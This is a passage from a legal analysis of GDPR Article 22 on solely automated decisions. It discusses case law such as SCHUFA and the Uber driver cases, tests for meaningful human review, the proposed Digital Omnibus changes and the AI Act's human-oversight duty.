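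The Court of Justice held in a single paragraph that the rule is a ban. It followed its Advocate General and did not discuss the arguments for the other reading. The Court noted that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach if German law contained no valid authorisation for scoring. The ruling also means that member states can no longer choose between a ban and a right to object, which Bygrave thinks the old Directive allowed them to do.

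Suppose that 40 of a bank's 1,000 loan applicants would object, if asked, to having a program decide their application. If Article 22 gives applicants an option, the bank needs a human decision only for those 40, and the law protects a personal preference. If it is a ban, the bank needs an exception to use the program for any of the 1,000, including those who would rather deal with the machine. A ban would mean that EU lawmakers had judged, on everyone's behalf, that companies should not normally decide this way. The claim that Article 22 codifies a shared moral view is therefore much more plausible if the rule is a ban.

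The ban on solely automated decisions doesn't show what the shared judgment behind it is about, because a ban may exist only to guard against a danger, as a speed limit does. This ban also doesn't apply when the person explicitly consents, whereas consent usually doesn't lift laws against things that society regards as deeply wrong, such as selling a kidney. It is closer to a default that the individual can waive. The exception for contracts weakens it further.

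The judgment does not record any objection by OQ to being assessed by a machine. If Article 22 were a right that applied only when invoked, SCHUFA could have argued that she had never invoked it. Because the article is a ban, it applied without her having to invoke it.

A ban also means that lawmakers must act if they want scoring to continue under the exception for national laws. Germany's new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, came into force on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, supported the aim of legal certainty after the SCHUFA ruling but thought the February 2026 draft failed to achieve it. It singled out the draft's complete ban on using address data. A fear that people will be penalised for living in a poor neighbourhood explains this limit on what a score may take into account better than an objection to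 machines does.

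## When human involvement is enough to escape the rule

A bank that wants to keep its lending software and stay outside Article 22 can have an employee confirm each refusal before it goes out. If her involvement is real, the bank doesn't need consent, a contract or a special law to justify the refusal, and the applicant has no right under Article 22 to have it reviewed.

### What "solely" means

The 1995 Directive also used the word "solely", and Bygrave read it as covering any decision made without someone actively assessing the program's result first. On that reading, a decision can be solely automated even when it carries an employee's name. Bygrave rejected the literal reading because people write the software, choose the data and set the cutoff. No program decides without some human contribution, so the right would have had no practical effect.

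Human involvement must affect the result in an individual case, so designing the program doesn't count. The food delivery company Foodinho argued that its courier management system fell outside Article 22 because employees had set the parameters by hand. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected this argument in June 2021. As Mike explains the decision, the program applied those parameters to individual cases without human input, which is the stage Article 22 governs. The Garante also applied the article to Deliveroo, whose automatic ranking of couriers controlled who could work the busiest hours.

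The test can seem too strict when a decision requires no judgment. Suppose an employer needs lorry drivers and its software rejects everyone without a lorry licence. A person chose that requirement, and a human reader would reject the same people, but the rejections are still solely automated because nobody looked at the results. This strictness is partly justified, since an applicant may have ticked the wrong box, and a reader who saw that she had driven lorries for ten years would suspect a mistake.

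In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party adopted guidelines on automated decisions, which the EDPB later endorsed. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the guidelines' main warnings. A controller can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

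Bygrave's test depends on what a person did in a particular case, which can usually be checked only in the company's files. Authority and competence are easier for a regulator to check, even before a system goes into use, because they depend on the reviewer's job and training. But a well-qualified employee with full authority may still approve everything without reading it.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

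Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested these ideas most thoroughly. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided several of their complaints by how serious the effects were. According to Mike, it held that temporary suspensions after a fraud alert fell outside Article 22 because they were reversible, and that ride allocation had only short-term economic effects. Ola's automatic fines for poor performance did fall under the article, because they were sanctions that changed the drivers' contractual rights.

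Another Amsterdam judgment that spring went much further, ordering Uber to take drivers back after a claim under Article 22, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). It was a default judgment, so nobody had tested Uber's account of its procedures.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did test that account in April 2023. Four drivers had lost their Uber accounts and the income from them because the company believed they had committed fraud. Nobody from Uber had spoken to them. Uber said that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated every alert by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports the court's view that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a warning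 and a temporary block, then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation.

The court therefore applied Article 22. The drivers had asked for information, and Uber had to give them enough to check whether the decisions were accurate and lawful. Its trade secrets didn't justify a complete refusal. The court ruled on two related cases the same day, one of them about Ola's "fraud probability score". Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms worked. In those two cases the court also disagreed with the district court and held that automatic ride allocation significantly affects drivers.

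The Uber ruling is mainly about proof. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team was competent and did not just approve every alert. It did not find that the team had actually failed on either point. A company that reviews cases carefully but keeps no records could lose in the same way.

Mike endorses a demanding version of this rule from the legal scholar Sarra. The controller must prove that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome, and general monitoring of the system isn't enough. Putting the burden of proof on the controller seems right, because it has the files. But the requirement about the outcome goes too far if taken literally. Suppose a program is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a conscientious reviewer reads every file and corrects the other five. She altered only five outcomes, so the other 95 decisions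 would count as solely automated. It would be more sensible to ask whether she could have changed the result and would have done so if the file had given her reason to.

The 2018 guidelines don't require the reviewer to contact the person, yet the court treated the lack of any conversation with the drivers as a sign that the review was empty. Metikoš and Ausloos, whose study of the case law Mike summarises, include the power to hear the data subject among the conditions for meaningful oversight. This is close to the reason the European Commission gave in 1990, that people should be able to take part in important decisions about them. It remains unclear whether a careful review of the documents alone would be enough.

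### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. In the Dutch authority's view, no human took part in these decisions.

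The decision therefore adds little on how much review is enough, but it conflicts with the district court's 2021 view of effects. That court had treated temporary suspensions after a fraud alert as reversible and outside Article 22. The regulator considered them serious enough, because a blocked driver can't earn anything through the app.

Uber has appealed the fine. It says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers one year and excludes drivers it suspended for suspected fraud.

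Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, defended the fine in words that sound like moral aversion: "A computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences" (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). But she had just explained that drivers suddenly lost their income, so she may have been objecting to that harm. A press statement is also weak evidence of the reasons for a law.

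A Dutch class action from 2026, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it sets pay and allocates rides automatically. The claimants can support the ride allocation claim with the Court of Appeal's rulings of April 2023, which found that the effects on drivers were significant.

### Reviewers who can disagree, and reviewers who can't

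A university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and calculated how likely each was to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that people made the decisions. Portugal's data protection authority disagreed in May 2021. The professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and no criteria for departing from them, and the authority thought they might routinely confirm the system's results.

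This was a prediction, and professors are usually confident in their own judgment. But a professor who sees "82% likely to be cheating" without knowing what the figure is based on can't dispute it, so she can only trust it or ignore it.

Spain's authority reached the opposite result in two cases. In January 2021 it found that Caixabank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgment when making credit and pricing decisions. In 2022 it accepted that staff at the dating app Grindr analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike doubts that the Grindr decision would be as easy to reach today, and suggests that regulators should check whether independent review actually happens on platforms that moderate millions of items a day.

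Caixabank still paid a combined fine of 6 million euros because it had not properly informed customers about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. A company must comply with the rest of the GDPR even when human involvement takes it outside Article 22.

The Austrian employment service's algorithm, AMAS, is a harder case. It sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work, using data that included age, gender, education, caring duties and health. Counsellors used the groups to allocate support, giving intensive help to the middle group and less to the group with the lowest prospects. Austria's data protection authority found the processing unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that finding because it considered the processing justified in the public interest. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's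 ruling and, following the SCHUFA judgment, held that whether the rule applied depended on how strongly the classification determined what counsellors did.

A counsellor who meets the jobseeker is in a much better position than an investigator in Kraków who has never spoken to the driver. She may learn that he has recovered from an illness or has an interview next week. But she must also be able to use that knowledge. If her office expects her to follow the algorithm's groupings and justify every exception, it is easiest to leave him in the group he was assigned.

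Genuine involvement also has a drawback for the person affected. Sarra points out that it takes the decision outside Article 22, which removes the rights to contest the result and to obtain human intervention. The bank's applicant can insist that a person reconsider an automatic refusal, but Article 22 gives her no such right if a loan officer made the same mistake. This difference fits a moral aversion to machine decisions better than a fear of error, because loan officers make errors too. But lawmakers may simply have left human decisions to other laws, such as the rules on appeals against public authorities.

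### How to recognise a rubber stamp

These cases depend on practical facts about the reviewer's job. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens covers most of these facts in its draft guidance of March 2025. It published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The regulator warns that the draft is not a checklist, since the context of each case is decisive. The table combines the draft's questions with the rulings above.

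| Factor | Suggests a real review | Suggests a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to read a case of this kind | A few seconds per case, or a daily quota |
| Information | She can see and add facts that the program lacked | She sees only a score or a warning |
| Training | She knows roughly how the program reaches its results | She can't tell what a score of 0.5 means |
| Criteria | She has guidance on when to depart from the output | She has no basis for disagreeing |
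| Power | She may overrule the program, and does so when necessary | She has no means of changing the entry, or suffers for disagreeing |
| Records | The company can produce cases and reasons | The company can only describe its procedure |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time for a review, because a parking fine and a mortgage need different amounts of attention. But simple arithmetic can show that a review is a sham. If two employees confirm 600 loan refusals a day and each works seven hours, they have 84 seconds per refusal. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, they can read only 84 files a day, or 14% of the total. The other 516 applicants have not had a real review, however able the two employees are. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), published with its final guidance, the authority named time pressure and an unclear system as two things that can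 affect the outcome.

A person may also have formal authority to change a decision but little ability to do so in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. In another, an insurer's agent instructs reviewers not to decide in the customer's favour too often. These reviewers have time, training and formal authority, but they still can't judge the claim on its merits.

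The amount of information a reviewer sees is important because a second look at the same data may add nothing. The draft describes a fraud alert caused by a misplaced comma, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can spot both if she sees the original entry, but not if she sees only the risk score. The order also matters, because a reviewer who first reads the label "potential fraudster" will tend to interpret everything else through it. The draft therefore suggests that reviewers decide some cases before they see the program's output, and that companies mix in random cases the program did not select.

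The override rate, which is how often reviewers disagree with the program, is harder to interpret. A rate near zero might mean that reviewers never read the files, or that the program rarely makes mistakes. If a company adds ten deliberately faulty refusals to the files and the reviewers confirm all ten, it becomes much more likely that they aren't reading them.

The Dutch draft also goes beyond the legal test to discuss which human qualities an algorithm lacks when a decision has to respect human dignity, and it mentions empathy and conscience among scholars' answers. It warns that good human review may distract from the larger problem that using an algorithm may itself be morally wrong. This is some of the clearest support for the aversion reading from any regulator. Yet the draft also accepts that human bias can be a reason to prefer the algorithm, and its practical questions are mostly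 about time, information and authority, so a careful but unsympathetic reviewer would do well on nearly all of them.

### When a person reads only one application in ten

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. Software rejects 900, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 applications. The software alone makes 900 of the 990 rejections, or about 91%, even though the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired.

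Binns and Veale discuss this kind of process in an article on multi-stage profiling. As Mike summarises them, it is unclear where in the chain the decision lies, and whether to measure its significance by each result or by the cumulative effect. The answer seems fairly simple for the 900, at least, because Article 22 protects each person individually and nobody assessed the result in their cases, however carefully the recruiter considered the other applications. In August 2026, a Berlin court ruled on another early filter, upholding a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits, as PPC Land reports.

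An employer might try to avoid the ban by having the software rank all 1,000 applicants. The recruiter reads from the top and stops after 100 applications, when she has found ten good people. The software has rejected nobody, but the applicant in 640th place still didn't get the job, and still no one opened her application. If the ban depended on whether the software labels her "rejected" or "640th", employers could avoid it by changing the label.

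Checking a sample doesn't solve the problem either, though it may improve the software. Suppose the recruiter reads 50 of the 900 rejected applications, chosen at random, and finds two that deserved a closer look. That is 4%, which suggests about 34 more among the 850 she didn't read. Someone who cares only about accuracy may be satisfied once the employer fixes the fault, but someone who believes each applicant is owed a human reader will still object that nobody read the other 850. Article 22 supports the second view, at least by default, because occasional checks don't amount to an assessment of each case.

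Tax offices use the same method for a different purpose. Software picks out 100 of 1,000 tax returns for an official to examine, and the other 900 go through. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that automated selection stays outside the prohibition, on certain conditions, if the decision about the person follows only after meaningful human involvement. The conditions concern fairness, and the authority's letter to the tax administration, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, requires the administration to investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and then to keep checking for it.

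In both examples, software handles 900 people without human involvement. The job applicants lose something, while the taxpayers generally don't, and regulators worry about the applicants. Someone with a moral aversion to being judged by machines could object in both cases. The tax example fits the view that Article 22 guards against harm, although the selection isn't harmless for the 100 taxpayers who are investigated because software flagged them.

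### When the machine writes the ruling

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals puts a human at the end of every case, unlike staged sorting, in which the people the software rejects never reach one. As Pasquale (2025) describes the plan in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, an AI system reads the hearing transcript and the documents, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one human referee reviews the recommendation. If he agrees, he signs and issues the decision. If he disagrees, he revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. The department expects a ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours.

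The GDPR doesn't apply to a Nevada benefits office, but the plan is a good test of the concept. The referee has the competence and formal authority to decide, and he has access to the evidence. Under Bygrave's test, the remaining question is whether he actively assesses the draft. He used to finish fewer than three rulings a day. At five minutes each, he could sign up to 96 in eight hours, but he wouldn't have time to read a long transcript before signing.

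Five minutes may be enough for a real review if the referee conducted the hearing himself. He already knows the case, and much of the three hours may have gone into writing, so he could use the five minutes to check that the draft says what he had already concluded. A colleague who has never seen the claimant could spend the same time and merely rubber-stamp the draft. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would have to know what the referee had done before the draft appeared.

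Investigating discrepancies may be a sensible way to find faults in the system, but it is worrying that only disagreement creates extra work, because this gives a tired referee a reason to agree with the system. The courts may not correct his mistakes either. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

Pasquale's main objection is that somebody should actually think about the case. He draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian judgment about a minister who was legally required to consider representations from the public but had relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the material, because otherwise he was considering somebody else's view of it.

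That judgment condemned a minister for relying on his human staff, so the duty to think for oneself didn't begin as an objection to machines. Pasquale objects to machines specifically, arguing that an AI lacks the lived experience that helps a decision-maker understand what losing benefits would do to the claimant. He therefore considers its draft worse than a clerk's memo even when both reach the same result. This is a moral aversion in the strict sense, since better drafts wouldn't resolve it. Its weakness is that a referee who took three hours may not have felt any sympathy for the claimant either.

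Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a reasonable way to make adequate decisions at a tolerable cost when officials have too much work. Claimants who wait months for benefits might agree. But this is an argument for automation, and a state that accepts it doesn't need an official to sign the decisions.

### People who only appear to decide

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate two questions that the Nevada plan treats as one: whether a human has a meaningful say in a case, and whether it looks from outside as if one does. Each question can be answered yes or no, which gives four combinations. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

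| | A human has a real say | No human has a real say |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to have one** | *Manifest humanity*: a loan officer studies the file and signs the refusal | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a loan officer signs every refusal unread |
| **No human appears to have one** | *Faux automation*: the website presents an instant check, but a hidden worker decides | *Full automation*: the website refuses the loan and makes clear that a program decided |

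A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives as decoration after it has lost its function, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. The human in the top right box is decorative in the same way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a vehicle registration office who tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper. The driver explains, pleads and perhaps loses her temper because a person seems to be listening, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

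The false appearance wastes the driver's effort, and it may also keep her from looking for a person who could help, because she believes that someone has already heard her objection and rejected it. The harm can also be legal. If a bank tells a loan applicant that "our lending team has reviewed your application", she has little reason to suspect that Article 22 applies or to demand the human intervention it may entitle her to. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that such deception can injure people's dignity, and that it makes public debate harder, because citizens can't argue about whether to automate a service if they don't know that it has already happened.

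A person can deliver an automated decision without deceiving anyone. Many people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a doctor than from a screen, even if a program made the diagnosis. Similarly, a bank employee can phone an applicant to explain an automatic refusal, as long as she doesn't pretend that the decision was hers. Her call may be kind and useful, but the refusal is still automated.

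Faux automation misleads people in the other direction. Users of a social network may blame an algorithm for deleting a post when an overworked moderator did it, and then demand more human review even though a person had made the decision. Article 22 would not apply to that deletion if the moderator had really considered the post, even if the user felt strongly that a machine had judged him. Because the law depends on how the decision was actually made, it can also protect an applicant who never suspected that a program had refused her.

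## Permitted automated decisions and the right to call in a person

If a bank's program refuses loans without meaningful human involvement, the bank must rely on one of Article 22's three exceptions, which are a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent. These exceptions fit poorly with the claim that the article codifies a moral aversion to machine decisions, because if it is wrong for a machine to judge someone's creditworthiness, her wish to borrow money doesn't seem to make it right.

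### When does a contract need a machine?

The contract exception covers only decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. How much the exception conflicts with the moral aversion to automated decisions depends on how strictly courts interpret "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically pick out suitable candidates without software. Reading 20,000 applications at five minutes each would take one recruiter about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

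Someone with a moral aversion to machine decisions could accept an exception this narrow. People often tolerate something they object to when the alternative is unworkable, and this employer uses the machine only as a last resort. But a small bank might also call its program necessary because it is cheaper than an employee. If the bank gets 50 applications a week and each takes ten minutes to read, one person could read them all in little more than a working day. An exception that covers this bank implies that a human decision is just a slower way of doing the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that people are owed a human decision.

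### Can a person waive her dignity?

Helbing points out that EU law allows no exceptions to human dignity. A defender of the aversion reading can reply that consent sometimes changes what an act is. A medical examination that would degrade a patient if a doctor forced it on her doesn't degrade her when she agrees to it. Similarly, an applicant who agrees to let a machine judge her may suffer no insult, in which case the consent exception wouldn't be an exception to dignity.

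The consent exception fits this view better than it fits a fear of error. A program that puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage still does so after every applicant has consented. But lawmakers also let people knowingly take other risks, such as buying volatile shares, so the point isn't conclusive.

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the applicant gives it freely and can withdraw it. A bank that offers only automated decisions will find it hard to show that the applicant had a choice. Offering two routes is much safer, for example an instant answer from the program or an answer from an employee within three days. Applicants who object to the machine can then avoid it. But if the employee takes six weeks, few applicants really have a choice.

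The exception for decisions authorised by law can't rest on a waiver by the individual, because a law also applies to people who opposed it. The best defence is that parliamentary approval makes the treatment less arbitrary. A parliament debates the rule in public and can repeal it, whereas a bank's customers have no say in the bank's software. But a parliamentary vote can't make some things acceptable, such as torture. The defence therefore works only if public purposes can outweigh the interest in being judged by a human, as they can outweigh privacy. The aversion to automated decisions would then still be moral, but not absolute.

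### French and German rules for public authorities

In 2018, France made broad use of the exception for decisions authorized by law. The same reform that kept automated personality assessments out of court judgments let public authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators challenged this before the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also feared that self-learning algorithms would revise their own rules, and that the authority would no longer know which rules it had applied in a case.

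The Constitutional Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the algorithm applies criteria that the authority has set in advance, and that the authority may still apply only the law in force. It also relied on three conditions:

- the decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main features on request;
- the person can appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal; and
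- the algorithm may not process sensitive data.

The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it applied to the person. The Constitutional Council concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The senators' first argument comes close to moral aversion, and the answer to it was essentially that people still write the rules. If officials set the income limits for a student grant, they have already made the important judgment, and the program only applies it. That answer is less convincing when a program has learned its rules from past cases, and the Constitutional Council barred such programs from deciding alone. But its reason was that officials could neither control nor explain them. A program could still decide alone if officials checked and approved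 every revision to its rules. The French ruling therefore protects human control over the rules but allows a machine to apply them.

In 2017 Germany began to allow fully automated administrative decisions, but only if a law permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgment. A program could calculate a fixed fee, for example, but not decide whether hardship justifies waiving it. The German rule is closer to moral aversion than the French approach is, because it leaves such judgments to people however accurate the program is. But lawmakers may just as well have chosen it because the software of 2017 was bad at making them.

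### Asking for a person afterwards

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still offer human intervention. Suppose a program refuses a loan because the applicant's income has fallen, and she explains that she is on parental leave and will return to her old salary in two months. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should take her explanation into account, so it is not enough to confirm that the program calculated correctly.

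The applicant can ask for a person simply because she wants one, without claiming that the program made a mistake. This is some of the better evidence for the aversion reading. But a person gets involved only if she asks. If the program refuses 1,000 applicants and 30 ask for a person, its decision is final for the other 970. Lawmakers who thought it wrong in itself for a program to make the final decision would probably have required human review of every refusal.

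Figures on how people use this right are easy to misread. People with a good explanation are more likely to ask for a review, so if the bank changes nine of the 30 decisions, it doesn't follow that 30% of all its refusals were wrong. Many people may not know that a program refused them, so a low number of requests doesn't show that people are content with automated decisions.

Delay can also weaken the right. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. By then a flat or a job may have gone to someone else.

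### The 10-euro phone contract

People can contest a decision properly only if they know what led to it. The Court of Justice of the EU considered how much a company has to tell them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, identified as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy enough.

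CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this explanation was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency still provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had already complied.

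CK challenged the city's refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency had to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also had to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could verify this information. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her showed very good credit standing, while its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

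The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the process as a reason to refuse. If its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her, it must explain why. The Court of Justice also held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have met the agency's duty by itself.

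The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer needs 60 points and CK has 52, partly because she moved house last year. She would learn very little from a formula with dozens of coefficients. It would be much more useful to know that she would have had 62 points, and the contract, if she had lived at the same address for three years. She could then point out that the agency has the wrong date, or argue that a recent move doesn't show whether she can pay 10 euros a month.

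Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. This is a sensible compromise, but CK may have to trust an official's check of a formula she never sees.

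The judgment gives little support to the aversion reading. The Court says the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It doesn't mention human intervention at this point, but that is weak evidence, since the Vienna court had asked only about the other two rights. The stronger evidence is that everything CK won would be equally useful to someone who has no objection to machines and only wants to know why the operator turned her down.

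The case also shows how hard the right is to use. The contract at stake was worth 120 euros a year, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had first sided with CK. The Court did not examine whether losing such a small contract is a serious enough effect for Article 22.

### The proposal to loosen the contract exception

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would let a company use the contract exception even where an employee could have made the decision. The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Cornelißen reports that a separate part of the Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

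Supporters of the change reasonably argue that an employee can in principle read any loan application, so if that possibility were enough to rule out using a program, the contract exception would apply to almost nothing. Banks would have to ask for consent instead, which would give applicants one more box to tick. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regards the change as the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22.

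The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that it alters the test of necessity. The second objection is stronger. The recital on this point, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. This compares only automated solutions with each other, so nobody would have to consider whether the small bank with 50 applications a week should let an employee read them.

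A middle course would be to ask whether a human decision would be unreasonably slow or expensive for the particular company. The employer with 20,000 applications could then use the exception, but the small bank probably couldn't.

The dispute matters for the aversion reading. If a company must consider whether a person could make the decision, the law gives human decisions some priority. If the company doesn't have to consider this, the contract exception gives them none, and a person becomes involved only afterwards, at the applicant's request.

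### What the Council changed

The governments in the Council accepted part of the criticism. EDRi welcomed their first draft for leaving Article 22 alone, but by April 2026 the position was less clear. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on the second draft, states that Article 22 is still structured as a prohibition with limited exemptions, as several governments had demanded. But the note leaves the Commission's point about contracts in Recital 38, as does the third draft, from May (Council of the EU, 2026).

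The Council had therefore moved the change from the article to the recital, which courts would still use to interpret "necessary". The phone contract case shows how much a recital can matter, because the Court of Justice relied partly on Recital 71 to find a right to an explanation, which Article 22 doesn't mention.

Barczentewicz would have preferred the clarification in the article and complains that the drafts leave too much to the EDPB, the board of data protection authorities. One of his examples, that the Board would specify the criteria for decisions based on profiling, is weak because the GDPR already gives the Board that task.

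The spring drafts may not match the position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026, because governments changed their minds on other points in between. In April the Council presidency wanted to drop a clause that would let companies rely on their legitimate interests to use personal data for AI. The October text includes such a clause again, which the privacy organisation noyb calls "digital expropriation" in *AI*. White's summary of the main GDPR changes in the October text, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, doesn't mention Article 22, which is weak evidence that governments kept their spring compromise.

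Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote is weak evidence of what these governments think of automated decisions.

The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have put forward on data protection and online privacy. Talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only after the Parliament settles its position, so the Commission's wording on contracts could still return to the article itself.

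## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and how reviewers behave

The EU's 2024 AI Act also tries to keep people involved in important decisions, but does so by regulating AI systems much as other laws regulate products. Its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the model's maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

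The oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, however simple the program | High-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the decision |
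| Who has duties | The controller | The provider and the deployer |
| What people must be able to do | Change the decision before it takes effect, or reconsider it on request | Monitor, override and stop the system |
| What the applicant can demand | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, an explanation | An explanation |

The AI Act gives a loan applicant no right to refuse a machine's decision. The bank must have people who can overrule the program, but the applicant can't insist that one of them read her application. The Act doesn't require anyone to read every application, so a bank could comply with it and still refuse loans automatically. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid those refusals, because the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

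### What Article 14 requires

Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
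- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or not use the system at all; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For a lending program, stopping might mean suspending automatic refusals until staff find out why it has started rejecting everyone in one town. Overriding means changing the result for one applicant.

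In 1992 the European Commission feared that officials would defer to computers, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act now addresses that fear in its provision on automation bias. But the article only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. A reviewer who knows that people trust machines too much can still put too much trust in the system she oversees, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether she does.

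The stated aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The article therefore treats oversight as a means of reducing risks. This aim doesn't exclude a moral objection to machine decisions, because fundamental rights include human dignity.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The confirmations must be separate so that the second checker can catch errors the first missed. If each checker misses 20 of every 100 false matches, about four get past two checkers who work independently, but all 20 get past if the second simply agrees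 with the first.

Moral aversion doesn't easily explain the two-person rule, because the first checker already ensures that a human takes part. The second mainly makes mistakes less likely. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

### What the user of a system must do

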